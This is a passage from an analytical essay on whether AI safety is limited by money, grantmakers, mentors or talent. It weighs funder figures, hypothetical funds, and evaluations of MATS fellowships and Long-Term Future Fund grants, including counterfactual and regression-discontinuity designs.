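Only the last two are shortages of grantmaker time. Muehlhauser also mentioned important gaps for which Coefficient Giving had received no good applications. To fill one, a grantmaker has to work out what is missing and recruit a founder, which takes far more time per dollar than judging a proposal. One commenter therefore thought the case for more grantmakers depended on how often such recruitment succeeds, and had not seen enough evidence about that. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far but gave no rate.

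Commenters also asked why Coefficient Giving did not hire more of its applicants. It had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, but according to an email that a rejected candidate later posted, it received more than 1,500 applications. Muehlhauser explained that it often ends a hiring round with too few candidates above its bar, which it keeps high partly because managers have little time. Many of its grantmakers joined straight from university, but it can hire only as many newcomers as its experienced staff can manage. A lack of supervisors therefore contributes to the shortage of grantmakers, as it does to the shortage of technical researchers.

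80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money could take years to spend. But Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the reviewer's former employer, so this warning adds little independent support to Hazell and Muehlhauser. The Future Fund's experience with regrantors is better evidence because it comes from a different funder. The fund gave regrantors budgets, and they found grants that its staff would have missed.

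### How many people does the money have to reach?

Another commenter tried to check whether there is a shortage of grantmakers by estimating how many people each one would cover. Assuming steady growth between and beyond Stephen McAleese's estimates of the field's size for 2022 and 2025, they estimated that about 1,400 people would be working full-time on AI safety in 2026. With 50 grantmakers, that is 28 people for each. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would have fewer than three organisations to look after, which does not seem overwhelming.

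A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low because McAleese's earlier estimates had missed some academics and company staff. But many of the people missed, like others already in the count, don't need philanthropic grants, so adding them would not necessarily increase the workload. The grantmaker's stronger objection was that the workload depends on how many people could work in the field if somebody funded them, a number that includes people whose projects don't exist yet and that nobody has counted.

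These estimates are also a poor guide to the effects of changes in funding. A smooth line from 2022 to 2025 would hide any stall in hiring in the months after FTX collapsed. The count would be more informative if somebody listed each organisation's staff every January and separated those who depend on donations from those at companies and universities.

Funders' budgets and staff have grown at different speeds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it organised $16 million in gifts and grants in 2022, $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) categorised the 89 recipients in the fund's main 2025 round using their websites, and found that about 86% of the money went to AI. Hazell estimated from archived staff lists that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for global catastrophic risks grew to between 2 and 2.5 times as many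 from late 2022 to late 2025, or by 26–36% a year. If the money they have to distribute doubles in a year, each staff member will have to give away much more.

Some teams have grown faster. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same year. Both would be good places to test Muehlhauser's claim, because if grantmakers were the limit, both should have made many more grants of similar quality within a year or so.

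### Money that has not arrived

More funding may become available. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, through donations and investments. Mowshowitz expected that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would be able to sell shares and donate the proceeds, and thought this strengthened the case for training more people. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a prediction market in spring 2026 put the chance of Anthropic going public by the end of March 2027 at 84%.

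A stock market listing by Anthropic would not fund AI safety projects straight away. Staff often have to wait before they can sell their shares, and many wealthy donors give through donor-advised funds, which let them claim the tax deduction now and choose a charity later. Gifts from Anthropic's shareholders could therefore rise by billions of dollars before AI safety organisations receive any of the money. A forecast should count shares, gifts to donor-advised funds and grants to organisations separately.

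The collapse of FTX is a reason to be careful about counting on the value of Anthropic shares. Todd's figure of $16.5 billion rested largely on the price investors had paid in a private funding round that month, and sixteen months later that wealth was worth nothing to grantees. Anthropic is a very different company, but a donor whose wealth is in one firm's shares can still lose much of it quickly. An organisation that relies on such donations to hire staff might have to lay them off just as other donors with shares in AI companies are cutting back.

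New donors may also have their own restrictions. A commenter on Hazell's post blamed Anthropic shareholdings for the lack of money for campaigns to pause AI development. The comment offered no evidence, but donors who own part of an AI company may well be less willing to fund a campaign to stop its work. Other funders may not make up the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, a grants directory. That is at most 4% of what Muehlhauser expected from Good Ventures.

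### A full account and thirty unfunded projects

A hypothetical fund shows how money can go unspent while good projects go unfunded. The fund has $60 million and receives 120 proposals for $500,000 each, half of them good. Its donors' rules exclude 20 proposals. Its three grantmakers can review 20 each, so they review 60 of the remaining 100 and fund the 30 good ones. This spends $15 million and leaves $45 million. Another 30 good projects get nothing, 20 because nobody reviewed their proposals and ten because the rules excluded them.

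| Change | Good projects funded | Money left in the original fund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $45 million |
| The same donors give $20 million more | 30 | $65 million |
| The fund hires two more grantmakers | 50 | $35 million |
| A new donor gives $5 million and has one grantmaker assess the excluded proposals | 40 | $45 million |

The fund's director could honestly say that there is plenty of money but too few staff, while the founder of an excluded project could honestly say that the field needs more donors. Averaging their survey answers would hide both problems.

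The fund could also pay for all 40 unread proposals without checking them. It would spend $20 million to get 20 good projects, or $1 million per good project instead of $500,000, and have $25 million left. If the bad projects were merely useless, this might be better than leaving the money in the bank for a year. It would be a much worse idea if some bad projects could do harm, for instance by helping companies build dangerous systems faster or by discrediting the field with politicians.

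A real fund could publish the numbers for a table like this one: how many proposals it excluded by rule, rejected on merit, left unread, or liked but could not afford. Its staff would have to record the reason for each decision when they made it, because most of them would not remember it a year later.

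## Studies that look back at trainees, hires and grants

A leader who says that the field needs more researchers is making a forecast. Outcomes, such as where a fellowship's alumni ended up, are better evidence because anyone can look them up, and they don't depend on what the leader believes or how a survey question was worded. But they are easy to misread. Able people who want to work on AI safety often enter the field without a fellowship, and a list of successful alumni doesn't show how many of them would have done so anyway.

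### Where fellows go

When it invited applications for its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups that were still active. The 10% counts alumni, several of whom may have founded the same start-up. A later MATS invitation gives "about 80%" for alumni without mentioning a cut-off date, so the two 80% figures may cover different groups.

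According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS's 2024 impact report points to a significant counterfactual impact. The strength of any such estimate depends on how the evaluator works out what alumni would have done without the programme. The easiest way is to ask them, but a fellow who found a job through a mentor can't know whether another job would have come up six months later, and a grateful fellow may give the programme too much credit.

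Follow-ups also miss people. MATS traced 18 of the 36 people who had stayed on for an extension after one of its 2024 programmes. About five months later, 11 of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety. The share among all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%, depending on how many of the missing 18 were doing the same. People with good news are probably more likely to reply, so the true share may well be below 61%.

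A larger alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 replies, just over a quarter of the roughly 450 people MATS had trained. MATS warns that the respondents chose to take part and were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and it treats the results as an upper bound. These warnings are more useful than the percentages, because different parts of the MATS analysis give conflicting employment rates.

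Zurek mentions a compilation of 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine technical and governance fellowships, which also gave a figure of roughly 80%. Its author worked quickly, extracted some of the data with AI tools, and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition. He asked readers to treat the result as a rough indication. About 11% of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so two programmes could each count the same person as a success, and someone in a second fellowship might be counted as having found a career.

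Zurek doubts that the true share of fellows who stay in AI safety, across all such fellowships, is much above 80%, and sees reasons it might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. Zurek also points out that fellows who care less about the mission may be less likely to stay, but that a programme has more chance of changing what they do. A fellowship that admitted only people who had already settled on a career in AI safety could reach 100% without adding anyone to the field.

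### Eighty alumni and sixty rejected applicants

Take a fellowship with 100 alumni, 80 of whom enter the field. An evaluator also traces 100 rejected applicants who were just as able, and finds that 60 of them entered it too. The programme added 20 people, not 80:

people added = 100 × (80% − 60%) = 20

At $25,000 a place, close to what the commenter from MATS implied an extra place costs, the programme spends $2.5 million. That is $31,250 for each alumnus in the field but $125,000 for each person added. The median respondent to the AI grantmaking survey also valued one more researcher at $125,000. A funder using that value would think the programme was worth four times its cost if they counted every alumnus in the field, but would expect it to break even if they counted only the people it added.

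Rejected applicants who are "just as able" are hard to find, because fellowships try to reject the weaker ones. If the 100 rejected applicants were less able, fewer of them would have entered the field even if the programme had not existed, so the comparison would overstate the programme's effect.

The timing of the follow-up also matters. If 15 more rejected applicants enter the field two years after the evaluator's count, the lasting gain is only five people, but the programme also got 15 others started two years earlier. Because people in the field expect dangerous AI systems soon, those 30 extra person-years of work might be very valuable.

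Even a perfect comparison group can mislead if posts are scarce. Suppose employers have 140 openings for these 200 people. Without the fellowship, each group would fill 70. With it, the alumni have better references and fill 80, which leaves 60 for the rejected applicants. The evaluator measures the same 20-point gap, but the field gets 140 new people either way. Employers who look back at their hires have a similar problem. Even if the five people Open Philanthropy hired in 2018 all did excellent work, we wouldn't know how well the runners-up would have done.

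The 2025 alumni survey gives some idea of how much of MATS's effect could be such displacement. Respondents credited the programme with better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Better skills can make someone employable. A stronger CV or a reference mostly helps a fellow win a post that another candidate would have got, though it could also persuade a hesitant employer to fill a post that would have stayed empty.

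### Just above and just below the line

Rejected applicants who only just missed a place are the most like the alumni. If a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70, the difference between a 71 and a 69 may come down to a reviewer's mood or one lucky answer. An evaluator can compare the later careers of people just above and just below the cutoff, and attribute most of any jump in outcomes there to the programme. Economists have used this design, called regression discontinuity, to study admission to schools and universities.

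It needs more people than one might expect. If *p* is the share of accepted applicants who enter the field and *q* the share of rejected ones, the number required in each group is roughly:

number in each group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 7.84 comes from a common statistical standard of a 5% risk of finding an effect where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

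| Accepted applicants who enter the field | Rejected applicants who enter | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 79 |
| 80% | 70% | 291 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

These numbers would be enough if the programme chose between the two groups by lottery. If it uses a cutoff score instead, the people who get places also have higher scores, and the evaluator has to separate the effect of the place from the effect of being a slightly better applicant. If scores follow a normal distribution with the cutoff in the middle, this takes about 2.75 times as many people, or roughly 220 on each side to detect a 20-point gap. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so it would need at least four rounds of that size, and would have to trace everyone and then wait for their careers to develop.

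The evaluator also has to choose the right cut-off. The useful one falls between the last applicant a mentor accepts and the first on the waiting list, and each mentor draws it differently. MATS (2026) describes an earlier cut-off in that round, when about 600 applicants with the best scores advanced to mentor review. Although this cut-off was set by score, comparing applicants on either side of it would reveal nothing about the fellowship, because mentors almost never ranked those who had only just advanced, so hardly anyone near it received a place.

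Some people below the line get in later. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the gap in career outcomes across the line by the gap in participation. If 90% of those just above the line take part, and 20% of those just below it do so later, the gap in participation is 70 percentage points. A 14-point gap in career outcomes would then mean an effect of 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 points on the people whose participation depended on the line.

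A lottery for the last few places would be simpler. Mentors probably can't tell such similar applicants apart, though they might object that they would lose good fellows. MATS found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. The link is weak partly because mentors rate only the fellows they accepted, who already resemble one another. Applicants near the cutoff also resemble one another, so choosing among them at random should barely lower the quality of the fellows.

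Both designs estimate the effect on applicants near the cutoff, not on the best fellows, for whom it could be larger or smaller. For a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, this is more useful than an estimate for the best fellows, because the applicants just below the cutoff would fill those places.

### Asking people what brought them in

Another approach is to ask people already in the field how they got there. Open Philanthropy did this in autumn 2020 for "longtermist" work, or efforts to protect the long-term future. This included AI safety, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the aim was to find out which groups, organisations and writings had helped people contribute, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

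In a companion post on CEA's forum, Rose reports that 217 of the 242 people invited replied, a high response rate for a survey that took about three hours. Each respondent could keep or donate $200. The absence of the 25 people who didn't reply can't have changed the results much. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. Advisers in each area recommended people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and some of those advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy and its advisers also gave each respondent a weight based on their estimate of the value of that person's career, so a few people counted for much more than the rest.

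Respondents assessed 34 possible influences. Organisations received 60–70% of the total credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. On a separate question that included conversations with particular people as an option, the organisations' share fell to about 40%, and individuals received about 30%. The shares evidently depend on the options respondents are given. A more robust result is that no handful of efforts accounted for nearly all the credit. Rose had thought it plausible that a few would have more than a hundred times the impact of the rest, but the data didn't show that.

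Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of all the credit that went to effective altruism groups. Open Philanthropy also found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. If advisers were more likely to know people from Oxford or Stanford, those universities' groups would receive more credit in the survey even if groups elsewhere were just as effective. This possibility makes the result weaker evidence that a funder should start similar groups at other leading universities.

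Rose calls the responses "primarily data about success stories". People who considered a career in the field but didn't pursue one are mostly missing, so the survey can't be used to calculate failure rates. A workshop that brings 20 of its 1,000 participants into the field will get more credit in the survey than one that brings in 10 of 50, although the second is ten times as effective per participant. A funder who sees only the credit would expand the first workshop.

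Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds this work, describes a second survey in 2023. 60% of respondents named something the team was funding when asked, without prompting, for the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). The staff member admits that Coefficient Giving had found some of the respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that a survey from Coefficient Giving could have made respondents think of its grantees.

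Studies that look back nearly always describe a field that has since changed. Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, but the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when the programme was new, so that figure is a poor guide to what MATS does now. The earlier survey, from 2020, mostly recorded influences from 2015 to 2018, because people who had heard of effective altruism often took two to four years to become known to the advisers. Even the MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 mostly looked for work before AI agents changed what employers wanted from juniors.

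The same post includes accounts by people whose careers the staff member considers successful, some of whom say precisely what changed. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, thought that meeting people at Oxford who were already concerned about AI might have made her seriously interested about six months sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", but he also credited a personal grant, people who encouraged him to start the organisation, and the philanthropists who first funded it.

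If Apollo needed all four, each can truthfully claim credit for the whole organisation, and anyone who adds up their claims will count it four times. In the mentor example with the $6 million budget, whoever trained the eleventh mentor and whoever gave the extra $600,000 could each claim credit for the same four new researchers.

The staff member uses the surveys and accounts to argue that many people whom large AI safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by building up the field. The evidence suggests that programmes can change careers, but the comparison also requires knowing what those hires would have achieved in research or policy. Multiplier says that it has no rigorous method for making this comparison.

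### Twenty-three grants, two years later

If a funder publishes a complete list of grant recipients, a study can include those whose projects failed. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, used such a list to examine the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Sempere searched online for what each recipient had produced and compared it with the grant's purpose. The fund also supported projects outside AI safety, such as a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and rationality.

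| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. Sempere could not judge another six, which had received more than a third of the money, so the share of successful grants could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. At first he took a lack of public information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five further grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest.

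Even successful grants are hard to interpret. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000, or less than ten cents a view. Sempere classed the grant as more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors or change society in some other way, which nobody had measured. Miles also had income from his viewers and might have made most of the videos anyway.

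A success rate near a half isn't necessarily bad. Sempere was disappointed at first, but recognised that a fund backing risky projects in the hope of a few large successes should expect many failures. He categorised grants relative to expectations, so a modest grant can count as a success and an ambitious one as a failure even if the ambitious one achieved more. His categories also can't show whether the last grants the fund approved were worth making, or whether those it rejected would have done better.

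Grant recipients who had already done the kind of work they wanted funded seemed to do considerably better. This suggests that money helps more when it lets a proven person continue than when it pays a newcomer to try. It also means that people who can't afford to work unpaid first may never get the chance to prove themselves.

### A successful programme in a field short of mentors

A fellowship can place most of its alumni without adding anyone to the field. Suppose a new fellowship trains ten more juniors in the mentor example with the $7.5 million budget, and eight of them get posts, a placement rate of 80%. There are still only ten mentors and 40 posts, so eight other juniors don't get posts. If the field had 20 mentors and enough money for 80 posts, the fellowship would have added eight researchers with the same placement rate.

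A high placement rate counts against the idea that the field has no room for newcomers, but how much depends on where they go. Of the 18 people in the MATS follow-up, six were doing independent research, four were taking PhDs, and only one was at a technical safety organisation. Someone who does independent research on a short grant because no employer had space shouldn't count as evidence that employers can absorb more people, even if the research is excellent.

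Having a job in the field doesn't mean that someone is doing useful work. In the compilation of 647 profiles, about 30 people worked at leading AI companies but outside their safety teams, and a safety team's research may also make its company's products more capable. MATS has mentors rate fellows directly and reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which is mild evidence that the programme hasn't run out of good applicants. However, most of the variation in ratings came from a single overall impression, and mentors may judge fellows against others in the same cohort, which would keep the average steady even if the standard of fellows changed.

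To find out whether training is the best use of the next dollar, a funder would have to study the alternatives in the same way. It could fund an extra fellow at each organisation in one group, fund an experienced research manager at each in a second, and give each in a third the same sum to spend as it liked. Two years later, it could count how many more people each group employed and have outsiders judge their work without knowing which group it came from. If the organisations with new managers had grown, and those with extra fellows had hired them instead of other juniors, supervision would be the bottleneck, even if the fellows had done well.
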